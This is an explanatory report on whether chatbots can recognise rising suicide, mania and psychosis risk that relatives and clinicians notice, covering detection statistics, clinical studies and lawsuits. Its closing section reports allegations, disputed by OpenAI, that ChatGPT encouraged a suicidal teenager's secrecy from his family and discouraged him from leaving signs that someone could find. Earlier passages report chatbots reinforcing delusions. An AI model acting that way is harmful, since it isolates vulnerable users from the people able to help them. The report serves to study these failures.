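# Whether Chatbots Can Recognise Rising Mental Health Risk That Other People Normally Notice

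## What it means for a chatbot to recognise rising risk

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a post by its maker, OpenAI. The companies that make these chatbots do not market them as health care, but many people use them to talk about despair, sleeplessness or frightening ideas, and some of those people are in growing danger. Escalating risk is danger, to the user or to others, that rises over hours, days or weeks. Outside observers, meaning people who know or meet the user offline, such as relatives, friends, teachers and clinicians, often notice it before the user says anything. A chatbot relies mainly on what the user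 types, which sometimes includes things the user has told nobody else.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a family in which the evidence was divided in this way. In the autumn of 2024, Laura Reiley and her husband saw that their 29-year-old daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, was anxious and sleeping badly, which they put down to her job search. By Thanksgiving she was worse, and used the word depression for the first time. She died by suicide in early February 2025. According to Reiley, Sophie's therapist had no idea that she was suicidal, and her best friend did not know how bad things were. Months later, that friend looked through Sophie's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry.

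Rottenberg's parents saw signs, meaning observable evidence that a person's mental state may be worsening, whether or not the person means to reveal it. ChatGPT received disclosures, which are a user's own statements about their distress, beliefs or plans. Months of suicidal disclosures are harder to explain innocently than poor sleep during a job hunt, but no one in Rottenberg's life had seen the disclosures. ChatGPT did recommend 988, the American crisis line, though it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. One can fairly say either that the chatbot recognised the risk or that it did not, because "recognise" covers several different things.

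### The clinical terms

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of being dead or of ending one's life. It is passive when someone wishes to be dead without intending to act, and active when they think about killing themselves. A plan adds some idea of how or when, and intent is the resolve to carry it out. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe a spectrum from passive ideation through planning, intent and preparation to an attempt. People move towards and away from crisis rather than through the stages in order, sometimes within a single conversation. Some people also harm themselves to relieve emotional pain, with no wish to die. Clinicians treat this as a distinct behaviour, though it is linked to a higher risk of later suicide attempts.

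A delusion is a false belief that a person holds despite clear evidence against it and that others in the same culture do not share. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Someone with psychosis may have delusions, hear or see things that are not there, or think in ways that others cannot follow. Mania is a period, usually of a week or more, of abnormally high or irritable mood and increased energy, with little need for sleep, racing thoughts and often reckless confidence. Severe mania can include psychosis.

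Insight, in psychiatry, is a person's awareness that their experiences or behaviour may be due to illness. It greatly affects what a person tells a chatbot. A suicidal person usually knows they are having suicidal thoughts and can decide whom to tell. Someone who is manic or psychotic may have little insight, and then doesn't believe there is an illness to disclose. Their messages will describe a discovery, a mission or a persecution, and a reader will notice the illness only by questioning whether it is real.

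### Care, flagging and forecasting

Recognising rising risk can mean responding to the user with suitable care, flagging the conversation as dangerous, or predicting that harm will follow. A system that does one of these well can still fail at the others.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger, or even reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. The company was working on an update that would have the chatbot explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest before any action. That reply is suitable care whether the user is entering a manic episode or boasting after an exam, and whether or not they would have crashed the car, so the chatbot can give it without estimating how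 likely mania or a crash is.

A chatbot can also be told that a message signals risk and still respond poorly. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on social-media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The models received each post alone, with labels describing the suicidal or self-harm content, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped to develop, and with both the labels and the protocol. Another model checked every reply against a list of 29 faults, including inattention to the distress and uncritical agreement. The labels made models more willing to engage with the writer, but they did not reliably reduce the faults and may have added to them in some cases. The protocol reduced the faults consistently. The posts were single messages and most of the eight models were small, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to the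 strongest chatbots.

The gap also appears in stronger models. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of them on 718 short conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side, and for each conversation they revised a model's draft into a checklist of what a good reply should contain. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for identifying the crisis, it still left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified, such as a particular crisis service. This count is strict, because in most of those conversations the model offered some other way to reach a person. The clinicians also had no shared definition of recognition. They agreed less about identification than about any other part of the checklist, because nobody had settled whether a reply must name the distress or can just respond in a way that shows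 the model has recognised it.

Forecasting is the hardest of the three tasks for both people and software. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A "low-risk" label can also be wrong, because someone may soon act on thoughts they never expressed. Clinicians consider what a person says alongside their circumstances and history. The strongest predictors are past attempts and past self-harm, but most AI systems have no access to that history. A flag is therefore best read as describing the person's current state. It can justify a direct question or a closer look at the conversation long before there is enough evidence to support a prediction.

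### Where recognition can happen

The replying model is the language model that talks with the user. At a minimum, it works from the current conversation. Some products add stored memory, which consists of notes about the user from earlier chats. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that this memory can help a chatbot tailor its support but can also carry a delusion from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a narrower feature called safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier danger signs, written by a specially trained model. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time, separately from its ordinary memory, and uses them only when a serious safety concern makes them relevant. As of May 2026, this work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Weeks of sleepless, grandiose messages might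 leave no summary if they never involved any of these risks.

A monitor is an automated system that scans conversations for danger without taking part in them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mainly about violence, lists several tools for this, including classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists. These tools analyse what users write and how users behave on the service, though the post does not specify which behaviour counts. A monitor could in principle also use account data, such as a user's age, a link to a parent's account, or the hours when they write.

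A chatbot can also run without such a monitor. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when users began to lose touch with reality in long conversations, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Automated checks can also make mistakes. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its system had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was.

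A reviewer is a trained person at the company who reads conversations that a monitor has flagged. At OpenAI, reviewers assess the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can therefore see more than the replying model does, but only in cases the monitor has flagged. Staffing also limits how much they can review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Reviewers also decide whether the company sends an outside alert, which is a message about the user's state to someone other than the user. The recipient could be the person whom adults can nominate under OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

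Saltz and Leibowicz sort the possible evidence by scope: a single message, a whole conversation, several sessions, the account, and signals from outside the service. What Rottenberg's parents saw falls in the last category. Such signals reach the replying model, the monitor or the reviewer only if the user types them or someone else reports them.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a monitor scans the conversations of 1,000 users for a month, and 20 of those users are at serious risk. The figures in this table are invented.

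| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitor flags the user | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Monitor does not flag the user | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all users who have the condition in the given period, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are at risk, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four flags are therefore wrong, though someone told only that the monitor was 95% specific might expect most of them to be right.

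The reason is that positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the figures above, this gives 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.049), the same 25%. If the base rate falls while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, there are fewer true alarms but about as many false ones, so the result drops. Real base rates can be far below 2%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

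Research on forecasting shows the same pattern in real data. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis, pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. But positive predictive value was only 6% to 17% at the outcome rates in the studies' own samples, and 0.1% when calculated for populations where these outcomes are rare.

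All of these measures also need a standard for who was truly at risk, which depends on the task. For a forecast, the standard is what happened afterwards, while for a flag it is usually a clinician's judgement of the same conversation. A monitor that flags conversations could therefore catch 80% of those that clinicians consider dangerous and still miss every user who was in danger but never mentioned it.

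## What family, friends and clinicians notice

People who live or work with someone can notice changes in sleep, spending or temper without being told how that person feels. This helps more with mania and psychosis, which often change behaviour visibly, than with suicidal thoughts, which a person can hide almost completely, even from a psychiatrist.

### Signs of mania and psychosis

Most research on early signs concerns people who have already had at least one episode and can say what came before it. Andrade-González, Álvarez-Cadenas and colleagues (2020), in *Initial and relapse prodromes in adult patients with episodes of bipolar disorder*, reviewed 22 studies of 1,809 adults with bipolar disorder, an illness that causes episodes of mania or its milder form, hypomania, and usually of depression too. Some signs appeared only before a manic or hypomanic relapse: talking more than usual,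 racing thoughts, more energy and activity, higher self-esteem, a strong interest in sex and spending too much. Loss of interest and unusually long sleep appeared only before depression. In most of the studies that measured how long early signs lasted before a manic relapse, the average was between a week and a month. But in one study, by Bauer and colleagues, a drop in patients' hours of sleep preceded a shift into mania or hypomania by just a day.

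Only five of the 22 studies drew on relatives or partners as well as patients. In one of these, by Keitner and colleagues, relatives seem to have been better than patients at noticing the outward signs of mania, but little else. Before mania, 47% of relatives reported changes in behaviour, such as talking more, compared with 22% of patients. Changes in thinking, such as poor concentration, were reported by 35% of patients and 18% of relatives. Before depression, the two groups gave similar answers.

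The early signs of a relapse in schizophrenia, an illness marked by psychosis, are less distinctive. Herz and Melville (1980), in *Relapse in schizophrenia*, interviewed 145 patients and 80 family members. Most people in both groups remembered poor sleep, poor concentration, loss of appetite and low mood before a relapse. The list in UNC School of Medicine's *Recognizing Relapse*, adapted from that study, includes withdrawal from other people, neglect of personal hygiene and unusual or disturbing thoughts.

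Studies disagree about how much warning these signs give. *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia* (Emsley, Chiliza and colleagues, 2013) reports that in Herz and Melville's study, 68% of family members and about half of the patients remembered at least a week between the first noticeable symptoms and the relapse. In a study by Birchwood and colleagues, 75% of relatives had noticed changes two to four weeks before relapse. Emsley and colleagues found less warning in the patients they followed themselves. Clinic visits showed no gradual worsening before relapse, and patients were still in remission at the last one. Looking back, caregivers estimated an average of 16 days between the first recognisable symptoms and the return of psychosis, and several patients relapsed within days. More frequent visits and more sensitive questionnaires might have caught subtler changes. Someone who sees the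 patient every day is more likely than a clinic to catch such changes, but may gain only a week or two of warning.

The same signs also appear in people who do not relapse. *Assessing early signs of relapse in psychosis* (Eisner, Drake and Barrowclough, 2013) describes their predictive value as modest. *Systematic review of early warning signs* (Gleeson, 2023) reports the 2013 review's median sensitivity as 61% and median specificity as 81%, so the signs would wrongly flag about one in five patients who stayed well.

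### Why an observer can be ahead of the person

The usual argument for relying on relatives is that patients lose insight as their illness worsens. In *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, Chang and Huang (2025) rated 52 patients admitted to a Taiwanese hospital with mania. Patients with more severe mania had poorer insight, with a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match). Elevated mood, increased activity and fast, plentiful speech were among the symptoms most closely linked to poor insight. Patients may therefore be least aware of their illness when it is most obvious to others.

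The figure of 0.81 probably overstates the link, because the mania scale includes an item on insight. The researchers saw each patient only once, after an average of about three weeks in hospital, so they could only compare patients with one another, not track changes in anyone's insight. Earlier studies that Chang and Huang cite do support change over time. They found that insight was worse in mania than in depression or remission, and that it recovered as the mania subsided.

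In schizophrenia, loss of insight is often partial. Among 67 patients in *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia*, 21 had good insight and 46 had a mild or moderate impairment. Herz and Melville found that many patients can report their own early signs. Families also have to learn what to look for. In interviews reported in *Perception of risk of relapse among patients*, some people still could not name any warning signs after a first relapse, while their relatives, who had been confused at first, had learned to spot the signs faster. Neither patients nor relatives have that experience during a first episode.

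Studies of how people reach treatment show that relatives often act on what they notice. *Pathways to Care*, a study of psychosis in Karachi, found that family members had noticed the first change in behaviour in almost half of cases. *Pathways to psychiatric care in Debre Berhan, Ethiopia*, which covered psychiatric patients of all kinds, found that relatives had prompted the search for help in most cases at every step towards care. But 63% of those patients went first to a religious healer, and only 19% went straight to the psychiatric service. Relatives can see that something is wrong without knowing what it is or where to get help. One caregiver in *Opportunities for Digital Health to Support Early Psychosis Care in Ghana* learned of the psychiatric hospital from someone at church. All of these studies recruited people who had reached care, so they leave out the families who noticed nothing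 or never acted.

### Signs before a suicide attempt

Changes before a suicide are easier to misread. In *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*, Hofmann and Wagner (2023) interviewed 15 women in Germany who had lost a father, brother, partner or son within the previous year. Thirteen had noticed changes but had not taken them as warnings of suicide, and only two had thought at the time that they might be. Many of the men had withdrawn, become irritable or slept badly. Some gave belongings away, and some abruptly left a job or a partner. The men often seemed calmer and happier in their last days, and relatives took this for recovery. One woman remembered being pleased that the man had cleaned his car and the basement, which he would never normally have done.

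Clinicians have training and can ask directly, but the answers can mislead them. *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) examined the hospital records of 76 American patients who died by suicide on the ward or soon after leaving it. The notes recorded the last thing 50 of them told staff about suicide, which was a denial in 78% of cases. Twenty-one of the 76 had an agreement with staff not to harm themselves. Yet staff notes from the final week described severe anxiety, severe agitation or both in 79% of the patients. Patients would also seem better, usually for a short time, and then worsen again, so a single calm meeting was weak evidence that the patient was safe.

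Without a comparison group, these percentages cannot show that agitation predicts suicide, since many surviving patients may have been just as agitated. Busch and colleagues cite some support from a study of 954 patients, 25 of whom died by suicide. Severe anxiety and panic attacks were associated with suicide within a year, while suicidal thoughts were not. The evidence on denial is still enough to show that a clinician cannot treat a patient's "no" as proof of safety.

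The problem extends beyond hospital wards. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, writes that roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder, and that most deny suicidal intent when asked (Insel, in *Chatbot Safety*). Some of them conceal a plan, while others may answer truthfully and then act on a later impulse.

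### What other people never hear

Many people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, pooled 94 studies with more than a million participants and found that 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told someone. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 12% to 82%. Disclosure was less common among people who had died by suicide than in community samples, and less common in speech than in writing online.

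Estimates of how many people disclosed suicidal intent before they died depend heavily on the sources researchers use. *Intent disclosure in late-life suicide* (Choi and Marti, 2022) used American records of 17,917 suicides by people aged 65 or older and found that 19.9% had disclosed their intent. Older studies cited by Busch and colleagues found much higher rates. In one, 33% had made direct threats within a month of their deaths, and the figure rose to 55% when less direct remarks were included. Of the 15 relatives in Germany, five had heard direct statements of suicidal thoughts, three had heard only hints, and seven had heard nothing. *Communication of suicide intent by schizophrenic subjects* (De Leo and Klieve, 2007) found that, among 1,863 suicides in the Australian state of Queensland, people with a psychiatric diagnosis had communicated their intent more often than those without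 one.

Many people who die by suicide have recently seen a health service, but their records often don't mention suicidal thoughts. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults* examined the records of all 114 people under 25 who died by suicide in Sweden in 2015. About 90% had seen a health service in their last two years, but the records mention suicidal thoughts for only 21% of the children and 31% of the young adults. *Symptoms and Diagnoses Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults*, a later study of the same group, found that 64 of them had a health visit in their last month. A record with no mention of suicidal thoughts can mean that the patient denied them or that nobody asked. Not asking is common in hospital care for physical illness. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, also from Sweden, found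 that about a third of the people who died had seen a doctor in such care during their last month, and that most had no suicide risk assessment.

Parents often don't know that their child has had suicidal thoughts, but asking only the child can miss cases too. Jones, Boyd and colleagues, in *Parent-adolescent Agreement About Adolescents' Suicidal Thoughts*, questioned 5,137 adolescents aged 11 to 17, along with a parent or another adult who knew them. Half of the parents whose child reported suicidal thoughts were unaware of them, and 48% of the adolescents whose parent reported such thoughts denied having had them. The questions covered the child's whole life, so forgetting may explain some of the mismatch. In a smaller study of Latino families in the United States, *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth*, caregivers missed more cases than they reported.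 Only the young person reported suicidal thoughts in 8.3% of pairs, only the caregiver in 2.5%, and both in 5.0%.

This kind of disagreement is found throughout the field. De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, describe a meta-analysis of 341 studies in which different people's reports on the same young person's mental health had an average correlation of only 0.28. An earlier analysis of 119 studies found the same figure. One explanation is bias. A depressed parent, for instance, may notice and remember more of a child's bad behaviour. Another is that children behave differently in different places, so a teacher and a parent can contradict each other and both be right. De Los Reyes and colleagues argue that recent evidence favours the second explanation. If so, a report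 of trouble deserves attention even when nobody else confirms it.

Agreement is a little better when the problem is visible. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* gives the average correlation from those 341 studies as 0.30 for outward problems, such as aggression, and 0.25 for inward ones, such as anxiety. Caregivers can easily miss sadness. In *Cross-Informant Comparison of Depressive Symptoms in Youth*, 26% of 1,043 young people reported it, but only 14% of their caregivers did. For bipolar disorder, however, *Research Status in Clinical Practice Regarding Pediatric and Adolescent Bipolar Disorders*, a review, cites evidence that parents' reports helped diagnosis more than those of the children or their teachers.

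### Hindsight in relatives' accounts

Much of what researchers know about the days before a suicide comes from psychological autopsies, which are interviews with people who knew the person who died, often combined with letters and medical records. These accounts are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was after learning what happened. Busch and colleagues give the example of a joke about death, which a relative may remember after the suicide as a statement of intent and may also place closer to the death than it really was.

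Grief can distort relatives' memories, so their accounts may include too few warning signs or too many. *The epistemology of death* lists guilt and social expectations among the influences on what relatives say. *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers* notes that families tend to remember the dead fondly and may deny or forget problems, but also that a diagnosis of depression made after the death may help them explain it.

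Researchers can partly correct for the weaknesses of interviews with informants. *Risk factors for suicide in Hungary* checked informants' memories against coroners' files and doctors' records, and compared the people who had died with matched living people. Such a comparison shows whether a behaviour is more common among people who die by suicide. In *Frequency of health care utilization in the year prior to completed suicide*, a Danish study of more than 11,000 suicides, 83% of the people who died had seen their family doctor in the preceding year, but so had 76% of similar people who had not died by suicide. The German interviews had no comparison group, and nobody knows how many men clean out a basement and seem more cheerful but do not die by suicide.

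The main strength of the American hospital study is that it used notes written before the deaths, so it did not rely on what people remembered afterwards. However, its two raters knew how every case had ended, which could have influenced how severe they judged the agitation to be.

### What an observer can compare and check

Many early signs mean something only when compared with how the person normally behaves. Barilla', Venco and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-Early Warning Signs of Mania in Participants of Bipolar Disorder Psychoeducation Groups*, asked 25 patients in Italy what small change they first notice before becoming "too high". Common answers were paying more attention to their appearance, waking slightly earlier, taking extra exercise, posting more on social media and driving faster. None of these would worry a stranger. The patients were well at the time and had taken a course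 on spotting such signs, so their answers show what a person can learn to notice. A partner who knows the person's habits could look for the same changes.

An observer in the room also sees how a person moves and behaves. Busch and colleagues reproduce one day of staff notes on a patient who repeatedly denied suicidal thoughts and agreed to stay safe. The same notes describe the patient as pacing, wringing their hands, and unable to eat or rest. A record of only the patient's words would have left out most of the evidence against the denials.

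Other people can contradict a patient's false account. Psychiatric News (2018) describes a study of 128 survivors of self-inflicted injuries at a trauma centre in Tennessee, 29% of whom denied having attempted suicide. Psychiatric staff found the circumstances suspicious in about 40% of those denials, sometimes because of what witnesses said or because the patient gave a conflicting story. Even so, patients who denied an attempt were more than ten times as likely to go home rather than into inpatient care.

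Someone nearby can also check by knocking on the door, ringing a colleague or coming back the next morning. But people check only when they suspect something. One woman told Hofmann and Wagner that after her brother died, the family found out he had transferred all his money to their mother, cancelled his subscriptions and left exactly enough in his account to cover the remaining bills.

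## What a text conversation shows and hides

A worried relative can check a bank account or come back the next morning, but a chatbot usually has only the messages. Four kinds of signs can appear in text conversations. Disclosures state the danger directly, while indirect cues, such as hopelessness, talk of being a burden or a goodbye, suggest it. Features of the language include loosened coherence, absolute words such as "always" and "never", and heavy use of "I". Patterns of use are the hour, length and frequency of conversations. Disclosures reveal far more about an individual than the other signs, but only if the user decides to write them.

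### Disclosures

Readers mostly agree on whether a message states suicidal thoughts, but they agree less on whether it endorses a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is a study of conversations from 19 users who had come to psychological harm while using chatbots. Three researchers judged 20 messages for each sign. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.86 for suicidal thoughts, 0.53 for whether a user was endorsing a delusion, and 0.34 for whether a user was implying that the chatbot was sentient.

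Samples of 20 give rough figures, but the gap makes sense. A user who writes that they have invented faster-than-light travel discloses a belief without recognising that it may be a symptom. The reader has to work out whether it is a delusion, a joke or the plot of a story. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that the chatbot drove him deeper into them.

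Explicit words can mislead too, because users paste in song lyrics, write fiction and play roles. Moore and colleagues used a language model to label the messages, and they revised its instructions many times to help it separate role-play from sincere statements. Two of the researchers then read every message the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages labelled suicidal but only 82 of the 133 labelled violent. They did not read all the unlabelled messages, so they may have missed users who referred to suicide with euphemisms.

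A typed denial of suicidal thoughts is no more reliable than a spoken one. Some hospital patients have told staff they were not suicidal shortly before they died by suicide.

### Indirect cues

The psychologist Jennifer Lockman says in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that people seriously considering suicide typically feel like a burden. That belief can appear in a message that never mentions death. A user might write that their family would have more money without them, or ask for help with a letter thanking everyone they have known. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect cues, including some that emerge over time.

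Most of these cues also have innocent explanations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who took up painting before he died. On the back of one canvas he wrote that the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of man. His father told KQED that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek philosophers' word for living well, came up 32 times in just three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. Hindsight affects how people read chat logs, just as it affects relatives' memories. The count is disturbing to anyone who knows what happened, but a reader who didn't know might have thought Mathias had become interested in Greek philosophy.

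There is little direct evidence on how well indirect cues, like goodbyes or talk of being a burden, separate people at risk from everyone else. Moore and colleagues counted only explicit statements as suicidal, which leaves out most of these cues. Their closest measure was isolation, meaning statements of feeling alone, misunderstood or cut off. Sixteen of the 19 users made at least five such statements, but many people are lonely without being delusional or suicidal. An indirect cue is probably most useful as a reason to ask a direct question, which a chatbot, unlike a researcher reading old logs, can do while the conversation is still going on.

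### Features of the language

Some researchers study how people write instead of what they write about, hoping that style will reveal a mental state the writer has not mentioned. Writing style does differ between groups, but these differences are much less useful for judging one person.

The evidence is clearest for the word "I". *A meta-analysis of correlations between depression and first person singular pronoun use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) pooled 21 results from 3,758 people and found an average correlation of 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people. For two equal-sized groups, one depressed and one not, a correlation of 0.13 means that a randomly chosen depressed writer would use "I" more than a randomly chosen non-depressed writer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

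The figures for absolute words look far better, but they come from comparing forums, and the average of many writers varies much less than one writer does. *In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) compared 63 internet forums with more than 6,400 members in total. Forums about anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts contained more absolute words than control forums. The difference was more than 3.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely values usually spread), which is almost unheard of in psychology.

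The published gap of 3.14 standard deviations is between forum averages, so it cannot be applied to a single user. Each forum had about 100 members. If forums of the same type differed only because of who happened to post, their averages would vary about a tenth as much as individual members do, because the square root of 100 is 10. Measured against the variation between individuals, the gap would then be roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The true figure could be higher, since forums also differ for other reasons.

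There is better evidence that coherence, meaning how closely each phrase follows from the one before, works for individuals. Software can estimate it by comparing the meanings of neighbouring phrases. Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, analysed interviews with 34 young people at high risk of psychosis. Their program used coherence and sentence complexity to distinguish the five who later developed psychosis from the 29 who did not, with no errors. With only five cases, luck may explain much of that perfect score. In *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis*, Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018) reported that a new program was 83% accurate in a second group of high-risk patients and 79% accurate when applied to the original group.

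These results came from spoken interviews with people whom clinicians already considered at high risk. Chatbot users type fragments, paste in documents and switch from a recipe to a tax form. A program that treated every abrupt change of subject as a sign of disordered thought would flag many healthy people.

### Patterns of use

Someone who hardly sleeps can send messages all night, so the timing and number of messages might reveal mania even when the words do not. In one extreme case from the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, a user and the chatbot exchanged 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day counting both sides. Another user had a single conversation of 5,067 messages.

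Yet the median conversation was only 14 messages long, so even people who came to harm had many short conversations. For 12 of the 14 users who supplied more than one conversation, the longest came in the first half of their history, so length did not simply build up over time. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is only a correlation. Romantic talk may prolong conversations, or people who are already deeply involved may have both more romantic exchanges and longer conversations.

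Heavy use is also associated with loneliness in a broader population. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The participants chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. A tendency towards loneliness is also much less serious than a crisis, and messages sent at 4 a.m. can have ordinary explanations such as night shifts, a new baby or jet lag.

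The model reading a conversation may not receive the time of each message. ChatGPT's official export files include these times, but the PDFs that some users gave Moore and colleagues did not. A chatbot that receives only the text of the messages also lacks the times.

### Who can see which signs

The table below sorts cases by who could observe the signs. The description of Adam Raine's case comes from his parents' lawsuit, the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025). OpenAI disputes that account. The two cases in the bottom row are invented but realistic.

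| | Visible to outside observers | Invisible to outside observers |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible to the chatbot** | A user in the study by Moore and colleagues believed that a chatbot was suffering torment, and showed it articles and accounts from acquaintances as evidence against its sentience. | Adam Raine allegedly told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that he kept from his family. |
| **Invisible to the chatbot** | A woman asks a chatbot only for recipes. Her husband sees her pacing, wringing her hands and leaving the food uneaten. | A man uses a chatbot for spreadsheets, seems cheerful at home and tells nobody that he is thinking about suicide. |

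Someone can see a sign without understanding it. The acquaintances in the first case had presumably heard something about the user's belief, but they may have thought it eccentric rather than dangerous. The user had described the belief to the chatbot in writing, and the chatbot dismissed the evidence against it. One person's signs can also fall in several cells, as Sophie Rottenberg's did.

However well a chatbot reads text, it can't help the woman who asks for recipes unless she starts to write about how she feels or someone else reports what they have seen. The man with the spreadsheets shows no signs that either a chatbot or the people around him could notice. A chatbot's distinct contribution therefore depends on how many people tell it things they tell nobody else.

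### Whether people tell machines more

Many people bring their distress to chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 24% of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health and 13% of American teenagers said they used generative AI for emotional support. The surveys do not show whether these people also confided in a friend.

Experiments suggest that believing the listener is a machine can make people more open. In *It's only a computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people answer questions from an animated interviewer on a screen, and told some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Everyone saw the same sort of animated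 figure, so the difference came from what participants believed about who was listening.

In another experiment, *Psychological, relational, and emotional effects of self-disclosure after conversations with a chatbot*, Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) told some of their 98 participants that they were talking to a chatbot and the others that they were talking to a person. Talking about their emotions helped both groups about as much.

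Neither experiment tested whether suicidal people will tell a chatbot what they hide from a parent or a doctor. The pooled studies of suicidal disclosure described earlier found that people disclosed more often in online writing than in speech, which suggests they might, but other people could read most of that writing. Lockman's remark about feeling like a burden suggests that people might tell a chatbot more because they don't have to worry about burdening it. They might also fear that a person would send them to hospital. If so, they may confide less once they know that a chatbot can contact someone.

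Individual cases like Rottenberg's show that these disclosures happen, but not how often. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a lawsuit by another mother, who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

### The case of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Both sides say he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. They disagree about what ChatGPT did in response, what caused his death and how much the people around him had been told.

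According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Late that autumn he asked why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad. He later asked which philosophy matched his view that life was meaningless, and ChatGPT named absurdism and nihilism. Adam added that he lived for his family. After these indirect cues, he disclosed in December that he found it calming that suicide was possible, but he also offered the reassurance that he never acted on intrusive thoughts.

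The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's secrecy. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see. Adam later wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to, and suggested that he let their conversation be the place where someone saw him first. The complaint says he also uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts, so ChatGPT had visible evidence as well as words. Fortune (2025) also reports an allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

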